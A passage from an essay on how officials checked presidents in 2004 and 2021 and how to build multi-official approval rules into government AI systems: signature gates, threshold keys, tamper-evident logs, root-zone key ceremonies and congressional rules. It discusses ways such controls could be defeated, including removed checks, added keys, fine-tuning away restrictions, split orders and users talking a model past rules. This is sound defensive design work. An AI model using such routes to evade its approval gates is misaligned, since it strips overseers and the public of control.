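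The board found that Clark had attempted to make intentionally false statements, because he kept urging the department to send the letter after Rosen and Donoghue had told him that its central claim was untrue. It did not find that he had attempted to interfere seriously with the administration of justice. It accepted that he was worried about the election, but the claim was about what the department had already found, so his suspicions could not make it true.

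Only the D.C. Court of Appeals can disbar Clark. It had not ruled by September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Fox*, and the press had reported no decision by the end of November. In May 2026 he was still a member of the D.C. bar in good standing and had recently appeared as a lawyer in federal court (Iyer and Polantz 2026, *Justice Department sues DC’s attorney disciplinary authorities*).

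That month the Justice Department sued the disciplinary authorities and the court to stop the case. It argued that they were punishing Clark for trying to persuade his superiors in a private debate, and that lawyers who fear such punishment will stop giving presidents candid advice (Justice Department, 2026). The concern is reasonable, since an approving official should be able to argue for an unpopular reading of the law. But the charges against Clark concerned a false statement of fact that he wanted the department to publish. A rule against knowingly certifying something false would still allow officials to give candid advice.

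Twenty states supported the disciplinary authorities in court filings, and fifteen supported the Justice Department. More than 500 former department lawyers also filed a brief. In September the judge received the last arguments on whether to dismiss the suit, and the docket showed no ruling as of November 25. Cummings (2026), in *Blanche Is Targeting the D.C. Bar to Remove Ethical Guardrails*, sees the suit as part of a wider campaign to disable the D.C. bar. The department's proposed rule on state bar discipline of its lawyers drew more than a million comments, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ’s Disciplinary Proceeding Lawsuit Undermines Legal Ethics*.

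Clark drafted the letter almost six years ago and has not lost his license. A lawyer deciding whether to approve the protest order could reasonably conclude that any professional penalty would come late, if at all. Even so, many lawyers would want to avoid years of hearings and legal bills.

### Five conditions

The two confrontations differ in ways that help explain why the threats worked.

| Condition | March 2004 | January 2021 |
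|---|---|---|
| How many would leave together | Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller, probably Ashcroft, and at least five others | Nearly all the division heads, the White House counsel and his deputy, and probably many US attorneys |
| How close the deadline was | One day when Gonzales went to the hospital; Bush then signed and gained eight weeks | Three days before Congress counted the electoral votes |
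| Whether the public would learn of it | The resignations, certainly; the reason, perhaps not at first | At once |
| Whether a willing replacement was at hand | Gonzales, for the signature; nobody obvious to lead the FBI and the department | Clark, who was in the room |
| Whether the president needed the department afterward | Yes, above all the FBI | Yes, for the investigations Clark promised and for the letter's credibility |

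The number of people threatening to resign mattered partly because it left few successors. In 1973 Nixon got the signature he wanted from the third official he asked, because the two who had refused encouraged that man to stay. In 2021 the people who might have run the department under Clark were threatening to leave too. Rank also mattered. The prosecutors who resigned over the Adams case in 2025 had less effect because the order came from their own department's leaders.

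A close deadline helped the president in one case and the officials in the other. In 2004 the program would have lapsed on March 11, which gave Bush a reason to sign without the department's approval and argue afterward. In 2021 Clark needed time for nationwide investigations, which a collapsing department could not have finished in three days. But sending the letter to Georgia would have taken only minutes, so the deadline protected the state only to the extent that Trump thought the letter needed a functioning department behind it.

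The officials' plan to resign together threatened the president with publicity even though the program was secret. If an attorney general, his deputy and the FBI director had all quit eight months before a presidential election, the public would have noticed and reporters would have looked for the reason. A president would have much less to fear from an attorney general who resigned alone over a classified protest order, because people could believe the resignation was for family reasons.

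Having a willing replacement mattered less than one might expect. Both presidents had someone ready to sign, and Bush had Gonzales do so. But Gonzales couldn't replace the FBI agents who followed up the NSA's leads, and Mueller was threatening to withdraw them. The program depended on the FBI much more than the FBI depended on it. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the program had played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

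The most important condition in 2004 was probably that the president needed the department's future work. An AI system able to do that work would weaken this condition more than any other. Clark similarly needed staff to carry out his plans. When Philbin told him that people would not follow him in pursuing theories the department had already rejected, Clark replied that enough of them would.

A joint threat also requires people to know who else objects. Donoghue could find out with one conference call, because the election dispute was not secret inside the department's leadership. The surveillance program was so secret that the White House had refused to let Ashcroft brief his chief of staff or his previous deputy. Ashcroft, Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin could act together only because the White House had given each of them access to it, mostly one at a time. If a rule named several officials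 to approve the protest order, each of them would know whom to call.

### Two readings of the evidence

On the simplest reading, officials whom the president could replace restrained two presidents. Bush and Trump had chosen most of the people who opposed them. Trump had the legal power to make Clark acting attorney general, and Bush had already reauthorized his program. No statute gave any of these officials a veto, so their only leverage was the threat to resign and the trouble that would cause. A law requiring their approval would probably have strengthened their position. In 2004, it would have made it harder for Gonzales to sign instead of Comey and given staff at the NSA and the private companies more reason to hesitate.

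Choosing officials for loyalty also doesn't guarantee obedience. Barr announced that the department had found no fraud that would have changed the election result, and Christine closed the Atlanta cases. Each had shown enough support for the president to get the job, but neither would endorse a claim he thought false. Donoghue's warning was effective partly because the people threatening to quit believed in the administration, so Trump could hardly dismiss them as his opponents' holdovers.

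The other reading gives more weight to who happened to hold office. Ashcroft certified the surveillance program throughout the year and a half that Yoo advised him, and objections began only after Yoo left. Goldsmith later wrote that the White House had wanted Yoo to run the Office of Legal Counsel and that Ashcroft had blocked him. If Yoo had run that office, Comey might never have learned of the problem. In 2021 Trump had a willing candidate in Clark but had waited until the last weeks of his term to try to promote him. If Clark had been attorney general since the summer, Trump would not have needed Rosen's cooperation.

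A president who remembers 2021 has an obvious reason to make sure officials are loyal before a crisis begins. Clark returned to government in Trump's second term and was running the White House office that reviews regulations when the board recommended his disbarment. Todd Blanche, who was acting attorney general during the suit to stop Clark's disciplinary case, had been Trump's criminal defense lawyer. Presidents have long wanted lawyers they trust, and these appointments don't prove that Blanche or anyone else would approve an abusive order.

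Even such a president needs the Senate to confirm a permanent attorney general, and few people are loyal, competent and willing to risk their careers over a plainly illegal order. But filling one office with such a person is much easier than filling a whole department with them. The threat of mass resignation in 2021 came from about a dozen people with different jobs, and Trump would have had to choose nearly all of them differently to prevent it. A statute that requires only one signature would let a president concentrate on one appointment, so it could offer less protection than the informal resistance did unless other people must also agree to the order or at least know about it.

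The evidence seems to favor the second reading for orders that a president can plan months ahead, such as the protest order. The first reading is more convincing when a president only thinks of an abusive order during a crisis, because the president must then work with whoever is already in office, and some of them may refuse.

### Cases that leave no record

Both confrontations became public through unusual routes. Comey described the hospital visit to the Senate in 2007, and the next year Congress ordered the inspectors general to investigate. A fuller version of the Justice Department's findings came out later because The New York Times sued for it, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*. Details of the January 2021 meeting came from an eight-month Senate Judiciary Committee investigation, the January 6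 committee and Clark's disciplinary hearing. Inquiries like these usually start because somebody objected, so quiet approvals seldom come to light.

The surveillance program offers a rare look at cases in which officials didn't refuse, because the inspectors general also studied the years before the confrontation. At one renewal every 45 days, Bush would have renewed the authorization roughly twenty times before March 2004, so the Justice Department would have certified the program about twenty times and refused once. One can't treat this as a rate of refusal, because the renewals weren't independent decisions. Most of them rested on the same memoranda by the same lawyer. The count does suggest that one famous refusal can follow many routine approvals.

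Ashcroft's approvals weren't necessarily cowardly. He wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying the program under a "misimpression" about some of its activities until Philbin and Goldsmith explained them to him. Even after they raised concerns in 2003, they advised him to keep signing while they worked on a new legal analysis. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the White House's strict limits on who could know about the program had undermined the department's legal review. If an attorney general approved the protest order from a misleading summary, the record would likewise show a valid signature and no objection.

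Officials can also restrain a president without leaving a record. An adviser may tell the president that the attorney general would never agree to something, and the president may drop the idea before anyone writes it down. In December 2003 White House officials told Goldsmith that they would "agree to pull the plug" on the surveillance program if its legal problems proved serious enough. If they had done so that winter, people outside the government might never have heard of the dispute. A lack of recorded cases therefore doesn't prove that officials whom the president can replace fail to restrain him.

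We can't tell which kind of missing case is more common, and the answer probably changes with the people in office. A year with no public threats to resign may mean that independent officials are talking the president out of orders they would refuse, or that he isn't proposing any. It may also mean that he has filled the posts with people who already agree with him and sign whatever arrives. Congress and the public couldn't distinguish these cases without access to the orders themselves.

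## Building the approval rule into an AI system

In March 2004 the surveillance program ran for six days on the White House counsel's signature, because the people who operated it accepted that signature in place of the attorney general's. Engineers could build an AI system that checks for the attorney general's approval before it acts and accepts no one else's signature instead.

This matters more for an AI system than for an office of people, some of whom might notice that the paperwork was wrong, but it wouldn't make any official braver or harder to dismiss.

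### How the system would check

Each approval would be a digital signature. An approving official holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and the system holds a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. The official's device computes the signature from the private key and the exact text of the order, so if anyone changes a word afterward, the signature no longer matches. The text should also include a serial number and an expiry time so that no one can reuse an old approval.

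The private key should stay inside separate hardware, such as a smart card that produces signatures without releasing the key. An aide who copied the attorney general's laptop would then not get the key, but one who took the card and knew its PIN could still sign. Engineers therefore need a quick way to cancel a lost card.

For threshold approval, the system can count valid signatures. Alternatively, engineers can split one key among several people, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three officials should be able to recover it. Engineers draw the line *y* = 7 + 4*x* and give each official one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Two points fix the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point is consistent with any secret, so one official alone learns nothing. Real systems use very large numbers, and curves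 instead of lines when more than two people must agree. Splitting a key is better for locking up data, but counting signatures is usually better for approving orders because it leaves a record of who approved.

The check should sit outside the AI model, because a model can misread an order or a clever user can talk it into breaking the rule. A small conventional program should hold the passwords to the databases and network controls and release them only after it has verified the officials' signatures. Then the model can't open anyone's records without approval, even if its training has made it very obedient. Forethought similarly suggests that autonomous weapons should have a hard-coded off-switch that doesn't depend on a neural network having learned the right behavior.

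The gate would also keep a tamper-evident log. Each entry would include a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the data. If someone changed an old entry, its fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so a person outside the executive branch should hold a copy of the latest one. A congressional committee could receive one fingerprint a day, which would reveal nothing about classified orders but would later show whether anyone had rewritten the log.

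### The keys to the internet's address book

A similar safeguard already protects the internet's root zone, the top level of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that the translations are genuine, and the whole chain of signatures depends on one key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, contracts with an affiliate to operate that key.

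IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the key to stay inside tamper-resistant hardware, which takes three of seven "crypto officers" to activate. These officers come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Enough of them must stay present while the hardware is active. A second group of seven holds shares of a key that protects the backups. Recovering that key takes five of them, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. No person or organization may hold the complete backup key.

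Every crypto officer's card has the same PIN, 11223344, and the policy publishes it. Unlike the eight zeros that Blair said once unlocked Minuteman missiles, this PIN was never meant to be the protection. The cards stay in safe deposit boxes at the facility, and each officer holds the key to one box. Two other people open the safes, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*.

The people who request signatures are also separate from those who provide them. Verisign prepares its request a month or two ahead, and ICANN's staff store it until the officers meet (CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, 2023). The officers usually meet four times a year, and each ceremony normally signs the keys for a three-month period (IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*). The organizers of the February 12, 2025, ceremony in El Segundo, California, broadcast it live, published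 audit footage and kept the next day free in case something went wrong. The agenda also included replacing two officers (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56*, 2025).

These ceremonies show that threshold approval with outside key-holders is practical, but they provide much less evidence about how well key-holders would judge an order. The crypto officers confirm that everyone has followed the procedure but don't decide whether a change to the internet's address book is wise. They also never have to hurry, because the policy only requires the operator to be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice. An attorney general considering the protest order would have to judge its content, probably in secret.

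AI companies have adopted a simpler version. Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to the weights of its most capable model, the numbers that make up the trained system, required authorization from two people. That makes the weights harder to steal, but it doesn't limit what the company's leaders may tell the model to do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes broader rules for companies on who may use powerful internal systems and for what, with a board to oversee those decisions. A government agency that develops its own models would need similar rules, because a test copy without the approval rule could carry out the protest order just as well as the official system.

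### Who can change the lock

As the NSA's trouble with its administrators suggests, the people who maintain a government AI system could remove the signature check. If the check were too well protected to remove, an administrator could add a White House aide's public key to the list of approving officials, and the aide's signature would then count. The administrator could also copy the data to a computer without the check.

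The root zone's operator deals with this partly through a policy committee, which must approve and document any change to the written rules or any departure from them. Its operations staff keep the list of officers. For a government AI system, the list is too important to leave to staff. Adding a key could require signatures from the approving officials already on the list. If all of them had left, nobody could add a successor, so the system would need a recovery procedure, as the root zone's rules require for a ceremony when too few officers are available. Because someone could also use this procedure to get around the approval rule, it should take days and notify people outside the agency, so that nobody can use it quietly on the night of the protest order.

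Forethought recommends dividing the development of advanced models among separate teams and having several people review all the code. It also suggests fingerprinting the weights as soon as training ends and storing the fingerprint in several safe places, so that regular checks would reveal tampering. Legitimate updates are a harder problem. Technical staff routinely fine-tune finished models, which means training them a little more, and this can remove a model's restrictions. An approval rule therefore has to cover changes to the model and to its standing instructions. These changes should require at least as many approvals as the most dangerous order the system can carry out. Otherwise, a president could get around the rule by asking staff to change the system instead of seeking approval for the order.

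This would be a serious burden if every software fix needed the attorney general's approval. Engineers could reduce it by keeping the gate very small and changing it rarely, while two reviewers approve ordinary security patches to everything else. Forethought also wants the safeguards to hold against even the most senior insiders, and wants a team of testers to try to defeat them under realistic conditions. To test the approval rule, the team would try to get the protest order carried out without the attorney general's approval, with help from one administrator. The rule offers little protection if they succeed within a few hours.

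Cryptography cannot stop the owner of the machines from building another system without the approval rule. A president could order an agency to do that. It would take time and several engineers, any of whom might object or talk to a reporter, although AI may eventually do that work too. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but expects most people who might abuse AI to do so only if the means are already available. That seems plausible for a president furious about a particular protest, but much less so for one who has planned ahead.

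### Which orders need approval

If a government AI system received 5,000 commands a day, an official who spent two hours a day on approvals, at ten minutes each, could properly consider twelve of them. The system could therefore require individual approval for only about one command in 400. The table shows one possible way to divide the commands.

| Kind of order | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
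| Routine work with agency data | Summarize storm damage reports | None, but the log records it |
| Reversible action on equipment | Cut off a compromised part of the grid's network | Standing authorization that expires |
| Irreversible action | Disable the intruders' machines | Two of three officials, for each order |
| Files on people in the United States | The protest order | All three officials, for each order |
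| Change to the model, its instructions or the gate | Add an approving official's key | All three officials, after a waiting period |

The gate can enforce these categories only if it can recognize them. It can count the people a search covers, check which databases the search uses, and check whether an action has an undo command, but it can't detect motive. If the rule applied to files on people "because of their political activity", the president's staff could describe the protest order as a public-safety assessment, and the software would let it through. The law can still forbid political targeting, but the gate should respond to scale and to the source of the data.

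People can get around a numerical limit by splitting an order into smaller ones. If searches covering more than fifty people needed approval, someone could ask for the protest files in groups of forty. To prevent this, the gate would need to keep a running total for each requester and each subject over several weeks, and it would sometimes stop legitimate investigators who happened to reach the limit.

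Forethought's proposal for military AI uses a similar scale. Several officials would have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, bigger changes in strategic objectives would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests geofencing, which would keep the weapons from working outside certain areas, and a limit on how much autonomous force one person may command.

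Standing authorizations are the biggest risk in this kind of scheme, because one signature can cover thousands of actions that nobody looks at again. The root zone's operator limits that risk by allowing no signature to be valid for more than 21 days or to expire more than 180 days ahead. In April 2020, during the pandemic, it revised its policy to allow signatures further in advance if there was reason to fear that officers couldn't meet. It must withhold the extra signatures until they fall within the normal limit, and the exception requires Verisign's consent and approval by executives on both sides. An agency could do the same with emergency authorizations for the grid. It would be better to define each one by the equipment the system may touch than by its purpose, since a lawyer can interpret a purpose broadly.

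### Three officials

Requiring more officials to approve an order makes a bad order harder to approve, but it also makes it more likely that a needed official is missing when a good order is urgent. If each of *n* officials is independently available with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* are available is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) for *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. The same formula gives the chance that at least *k* officials wrongly approve an order, if *p* is instead the probability that each official independently does so.

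Suppose each official is reachable 95 percent of the time and would approve an abusive order 20 percent of the time. The last column is for the case where every official is reachable.

| Rule | Enough officials are reachable | Enough officials wrongly approve |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 95% | 20% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 10.4% |
| Three of three | 85.7% | 0.8% |
| Three of five | 99.9% | 5.8% |
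| Three of seven | Over 99.99% | 14.8% |

Requiring all three officials to approve would leave the grid undefended about one time in seven. Requiring only two of three nearly eliminates that problem but makes an abusive order thirteen times as likely to get through. Three of three is better for the protest order, which can wait a week. Three of five does better than two of three in both columns, but it requires finding five suitable people. The root zone's threshold of three of seven would be a poor choice for judging orders. It works for the root zone because the officers there are checking a procedure, and the main danger is that too few of them can travel.

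These figures get much worse when officials are loyal to the president. Suppose the president has appointed one official who will sign anything, and the other two still each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving. The chance of an abusive order getting through rises from 0.8 percent to 4 percent under three of three, and from 10.4 percent to 36 percent under two of three. With two such loyalists, an abusive order always gets through under two of three. Under three of three, it still needs the last official's approval, so it gets through 20 percent of the time.

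This can happen even if the officials are not servile. Suppose each of three officials has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving an order, and that they vote as one person half the time and decide independently the other half. The chance that all three wrongly approve is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8%, or 10.4 percent, the same as under a rule requiring approval from two of three fully independent officials.

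Officials can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading summary, as Ashcroft's certifications of the surveillance program showed. With a government AI system, the model might write the summary. The gate should instead give each official a plain list, taken directly from the order, of the people and databases it covers.

The officials' chances of being reachable aren't independent either, because an attack on the grid could also disrupt telephones. If there were a 10 percent chance that the attack cut off all three officials at once, the two-of-three rule would work only about 89 percent of the time.

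### The dual key in Bosnia

From 1993 to 1995, the United Nations and NATO both had to agree before NATO could bomb Bosnian Serb forces, and the arrangement became notorious for paralysis. In August 1993, when those forces were close to cutting off Sarajevo, NATO offered air power to support the UN peacekeepers in Bosnia. Under the agreement of August 9, the UN secretary-general had to authorize the first use of air power. After that, each air strike needed the consent of both the UN force commander and NATO's southern commander. People called this the "dual key".

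*The fall of Srebrenica* (United Nations, 1999) describes how NATO and the UN wanted different things. NATO hoped to force the Bosnian Serbs to lift the siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials worried about retaliation against their lightly armed troops. The Bosnian Serbs did pull back from key positions that month, and UN commanders partly credited the threat of air strikes.

A Dutch battalion was stationed in Srebrenica to protect the besieged town, which the Security Council had declared a safe area. Bosnian Serb forces attacked on July 6, 1995. That afternoon the Dutch commander asked for close air support, which is the use of aircraft to defend his own troops. His superiors in Tuzla passed the request to Sarajevo, where a staff officer discouraged it because he thought the attack didn't meet the UN's requirement that air support be a last resort. The same officer discouraged another request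 on July 8. Neither request reached the force commander's headquarters in Zagreb, so on July 9 an aide there could truthfully say that the headquarters had received none, according to the United Nations.

On July 11, NATO aircraft were in the air from 6 a.m. The Dutch battalion, which had expected air strikes, sent a request for close air support at 7:45. It took until about 10 to reach Sarajevo, perhaps because it was on the wrong form or a fax line was down. By then the planes were about to return to Italy to refuel. The request reached Zagreb around 11, and the UN's senior envoy approved it at 12:17. The town had fallen by about 2:30. Ten minutes later two aircraft dropped two bombs. The attackers threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they were holding, the Dutch defense minister asked for the bombing to stop, and the UN called it off. In the following days, Bosnian Serb forces executed thousands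 of men and boys.

Participants in a review by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response. According to RFE/RL, David Harland, who helped write the UN's report, blamed the UN's command structure for the failure to use air power, which he thought had contributed greatly to the town's fall. But NATO never withheld its consent in those days. Every refusal came from within the UN. A request had to pass through several headquarters, and officers lower down could stop it before the people who held the key saw it, so requiring only the UN's approval would have been about as slow.

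The UN's commanders also had reason to hesitate, because their own soldiers were the ones likely to be taken hostage. In late August 1995, before NATO's major air campaign, General Rupert Smith, the commander of UN troops in Bosnia, asked for a 24-hour delay so that peacekeepers could move to defensible positions. The UN force commander, General Bernard Janvier, also had to return and approve the targets. He accepted ten of the thirteen that Smith and a NATO general had proposed, according to a US Department of Defense account. Two-key approval could work when the approver's own people were less exposed and both organizations had decided to act.

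A standing authorization saves time only if the people on duty know about it. On July 11, the UN leaders signed the form they had received on July 9, which they regarded as a standing request that needed only updated targets. The officers in Tuzla and Srebrenica apparently didn't know this and spent part of the morning on the paperwork.

### Ten minutes on the grid

For the grid order, January's standing authorization would let the system isolate compromised equipment as soon as it detected the intruders. Everyone on duty would know about the authorization and have practiced using it.

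Disabling the intruders' machines would require approval from two of the three officials. The president's order would go directly to all three officials' devices at the same time, so that no staff officer could hold it back as the one in Sarajevo did. The log would record when each official received the order and how each answered. A 95 percent chance of reaching each official within ten minutes is probably optimistic unless the officials keep a duty roster. If the chance were 80 percent for each, at least two of the three would be reachable 89.6 percent of the time.

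If only one official had answered by the eighth minute, the rule could let the system act on that official's signature and the president's. The other officials would then have two hours to ratify the decision. Letting the order lapse wouldn't repair machines that the system had already disabled, so a refusal to ratify would need some other consequence. For example, the gate could close the emergency route until the officials reopened it, and notify the congressional intelligence committees. This would slow some legitimate responses to the next attack.

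Presidents and agencies would be tempted to use the emergency route for everything. Limiting how often they could use it would help, but restricting what it gives access to would be more reliable. The emergency credential should work only on network controls, never on personal records, so nobody could push the protest order through by calling the protest an emergency.

### One signature without a department

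Clark needed prosecutors to carry out his plans, and Bush needed the FBI to follow up the NSA's leads. A president with a capable AI system and one willing attorney general would need neither. For a rough estimate of the check that the approval rule would have to replace, suppose the protest order takes thirty investigators, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing openly or telling a reporter. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. If the attorney general also has a 20 percent chance of approving the order, it goes through without an open refusal or a leak only about 4 percent of the time. With an AI system doing the investigators' work, the figure is 20 percent. The real gap may be smaller, because colleagues influence one another and a single refusal often only delays an order.

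Requiring more signatures in Washington would help less than it seems, because the same president chooses all the officials who would sign. Forethought's other proposal for military AI may be more useful. It would keep the existing chain of command but put each small group of weapons under a different junior officer, so that a general could command many weapons only through many people.

A civilian version could divide the protest files by place. The gate could require the local US attorney, one of 93 in the country, to approve opening each file on someone who lives in that district. If the organizers lived in forty districts, the president would need forty willing prosecutors instead of one attorney general. This would be slow, but the protest order is not urgent. Many US attorneys would defer to Washington. A president could also move the job to an agency where one official covers the whole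 country, so the statute would have to require local approval before any agency's system could open the records.

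## Rules that make it harder to replace a refusing official

A system that checks for the attorney general's signature will accept it from whoever holds the office that day. Since *Slaughter*, Congress almost certainly can't forbid a president to dismiss an attorney general who refuses. Congress can still decide who may use the approval power next, how soon they may use it, and who is told about the change. Before that decision, Nielson and Walker (2023) similarly argued in *Congress's Anti-Removal Power* that Congress can discourage dismissals it can't prohibit, partly because a president needs the Senate to confirm a permanent successor.

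How courts would treat such rules is partly guesswork. An analyst writing for Lawfare read *Slaughter* and *Cook* twice and still wasn't sure how far the reasoning goes. The rules are easiest to compare as additions to the statute most likely to survive in court, which would forbid federal staff from using AI to compile files on people unless the attorney general finds evidence of a crime.

### Who may sign after a dismissal

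Congress could let only Senate-confirmed officials approve files, but the statute would have to require confirmation to the approving office itself. Accepting confirmation to any post would achieve very little, because the Senate had already confirmed Taney, Bork and Clark to other jobs when their presidents turned to them.

The approval rule should also expressly exclude acting officials, because an acting attorney general can otherwise do nearly everything a confirmed one can. The Vacancies Act's 210-day limit on acting service would not stop an order that takes one night, although Friedman argues in *The Slaughter Panic Is Overblown*, a personal newsletter, that the Act already restrains presidents severely. Under an express ban, the president could still name an acting attorney general, who would run the department but could not approve a file.

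A president could get round the ban by dismissing a doubtful attorney general in a quiet year and having the Senate confirm a more compliant one before giving the order. He could also try a recess appointment, which the Constitution allows while the Senate is away. The Senate can usually prevent recess appointments by meeting briefly every few days, because the Supreme Court held in 2014 that a break of less than ten days is ordinarily too short. The president could also claim an inherent power to name temporary officials outside the Vacancies Act. Lawsuits over the leadership of two small foreign-aid agencies have raised the question of whether this power exists, according to Lawfare. Congress could prepare for this claim by limiting an acting official's power to approve orders instead of the president's power to appoint one. A court could then accept that the president may name an acting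 attorney general and still hold that this person's approval has no effect.

The ban fits fairly well with *Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that nobody may "saddle" a president with officials he can't work with, and an empty office doesn't do that. Roberts also left the Senate free to reject the people a president prefers. Excluding recess appointees is riskier, because their commissions come from the Constitution itself.

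Congress could add a short term of office. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, James Madison proposed one for the comptroller of the Treasury in 1789. The comptroller would have served for a fixed number of years unless the president removed him sooner, and the Senate would have had to consent to each reappointment. To be reappointed, an attorney general with a two-year term would have to face senators who could ask about every file. But the office would fall vacant more often.

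### A delay after every departure

The approval power could lapse when an attorney general leaves and return only after a fixed period, such as 60 days, even if a successor has been confirmed. Dismissing the attorney general would then not help to get an urgent order approved in time. In the case of the protest order, the delay would give reporters, judges and members of Congress two months to ask why the attorney general had left.

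Suppose the attorney general in office has a one-in-three chance of approving the protest order, and each successor has a nine-in-ten chance. If the first one refuses, the president needs 1.1 dismissals on average, which would take about 67 days at 60 days each. Extra signatures add little protection once the president can find loyal successors, but the 60-day delay is the same however loyal the successor is.

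A patient president could wait out the suspension or replace the official early. The suspension should follow any departure, since a president can also ask for a resignation, as Trump did with Sessions, or promote the official, as Jackson did with McLane. Covering every departure would also help in court, because a suspension that followed only dismissals would look like a penalty for using a power that *Slaughter* gives the president. If it also followed deaths and retirements, it would look more like an ordinary procedural rule, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable procedures for how agencies use their powers. Congress could also give the 60-day suspension a practical purpose, such as letting a new attorney general learn how the system selects people.

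### Telling Congress

The software that checks signatures could notify the judiciary committees of both chambers within a day of each request, approval, refusal and change of approving official. The notices should cover more than refusals because a president could ask the attorney general informally, hear "no", and install a successor before anyone submitted a request. If the committees received every notice, they would see, for example, a change of attorney general followed two months later by a request for files on four hundred people.

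The administration could classify the notices or restrict them to a few senior members of Congress. Those members couldn't easily publish what they learned, although the Constitution protects what they say in debate. The administration might also revive the executive branch's 1988 objection over the AIDS pamphlet, that Congress can't keep the president from supervising his subordinates' statements.

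An office that works for Congress would avoid much of this. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and it distinguished powers of an "investigative and informative nature" from the power to enforce the law. Congress could therefore have an independent office keep a copy of the log and investigate each dismissal, as long as the office couldn't approve or block anything. The president would have no power to dismiss its head. But the office's reports would matter only if Congress wanted to act on them. In 1834, for example, the House sided with Jackson even though his dismissal of Duane was widely known.

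### Several departments, or a commission

The rules could require a second department to agree. For example, the attorney general would judge whether there is evidence of a crime, and the head of the agency that collected the records would judge whether the search is limited to the records it needs. Neither official works for the other, so the president would have to find compliant people in both departments.

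A president could try to put one person in both jobs. Trump chose Pulte as acting director of national intelligence while Pulte ran the housing finance agency. The statute should bar one person from giving both approvals. It should also say that the duty to approve stays with the agency that originally collected the records, because otherwise staff could copy them to a department with a friendlier head. In court, requiring a second department's approval would probably meet the same objection as requiring the first's, that a subordinate's consent limits the president.

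A commission could also hold the approval power. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service suggested two procedural rules for such bodies. A quorum rule stops a commission from acting with too few members present. The National Transportation Safety Board has one, though many commissions don't. A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority of votes. If an approval commission had five members, at most three of them from the president's party, and every file needed four votes, at least one member from outside that party would have to agree.

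Dismissals could defeat a badly drafted approval rule. Trump dismissed both Democrats on the FTC in March 2025, leaving two Republicans in charge. If the law counted votes as a share of the members in office, two members of the president's party could approve anything. An article in The Bulwark proposes barring agencies from acting until a bipartisan slate of commissioners is seated. Under that rule, a president who dismissed the other party's members would shut the commission down and get no files.

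This works only because the president wants the commission to act. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar, 2026) describes a counterexample, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. In March 2025 one member retired and Trump dismissed another, which left a single member and no quorum. The board couldn't decide cases while the administration dismissed thousands of employees. A quorum rule therefore suits a body that gives permission, but it can harm the people an appeals body protects.

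The president could also pick a member of the other party who agrees with him. A quorum rule is probably safe in court, but a veto for the other party is more doubtful, because a commission that needs a political opponent's vote resembles the state councils Roberts criticized even more than an attorney general does.

### Cutting off the money

Congress could forbid agencies to spend anything on the files while an approving office is vacant. This rule is probably the most likely of these to survive a court challenge, because Justice Gorsuch called appropriations the most notable tool Congress still has for influencing how presidents use delegated power. The Antideficiency Act already bars federal employees from spending more than Congress has provided, and violators can be prosecuted.

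Compiling the files would cost very little, because the computers would already be running and the staff already on salary. The ban would therefore have to cover staff time and computing paid for from any account, including a contractor's. The president also controls the Justice Department, which would decide whether to prosecute. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a later administration could prosecute unless the president had issued pardons. Some officials would still hesitate, because they would have to trust a promise of a pardon.

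Spending conditions in annual laws also expire with the funding they cover. A permanent statute would be better, and Congress should limit it to the files so that a vacancy at the Justice Department doesn't shut down the defense of the grid.

### Congress as the approver

Congress can't give one chamber or committee a veto over how agencies use AI, but it can require a new law before they use it for certain purposes. O'Keefe proposes that Congress list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments inside the country, for which federal agencies could not use AI without specific permission. Testing and development would be permitted in advance, as would narrow AI systems, which seem unlikely to displace civil servants on a dangerous scale.

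To deploy anything else, the president would send Congress a report on the system, its safeguards, its test results, who may operate it and for what purposes, and which later changes are allowed. After negotiation, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill permitting that deployment. O'Keefe compares the process to confirmation hearings, in which senators judge a particular nominee without having to define good character in a statute. Employees who willfully broke the ban, and suppliers who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

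Approval by Congress has the strongest constitutional footing of any approval from outside the executive branch, because Congress gives it by passing laws. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly forbids the use of regular troops for domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. Gorsuch pointed out that Congress can delegate a power by simple majority but may need a two-thirds majority to take it back, because the president can veto the attempt. An expiry date would help with this, because the president would have to ask Congress for a new law once the permission expired.

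Critics can object that Congress is too divided and knows too little about the technology to judge AI systems, and that it might block useful ones. O'Keefe agrees these concerns are reasonable. He proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate staffs for the majority and minority and some shared experts, which could also examine classified systems. The office would give Congress more technical knowledge but do much less to reduce its divisions, and he doubts it would wake Congress from its "current slumber". His main reply is that automating the executive branch without more oversight would be disastrous.

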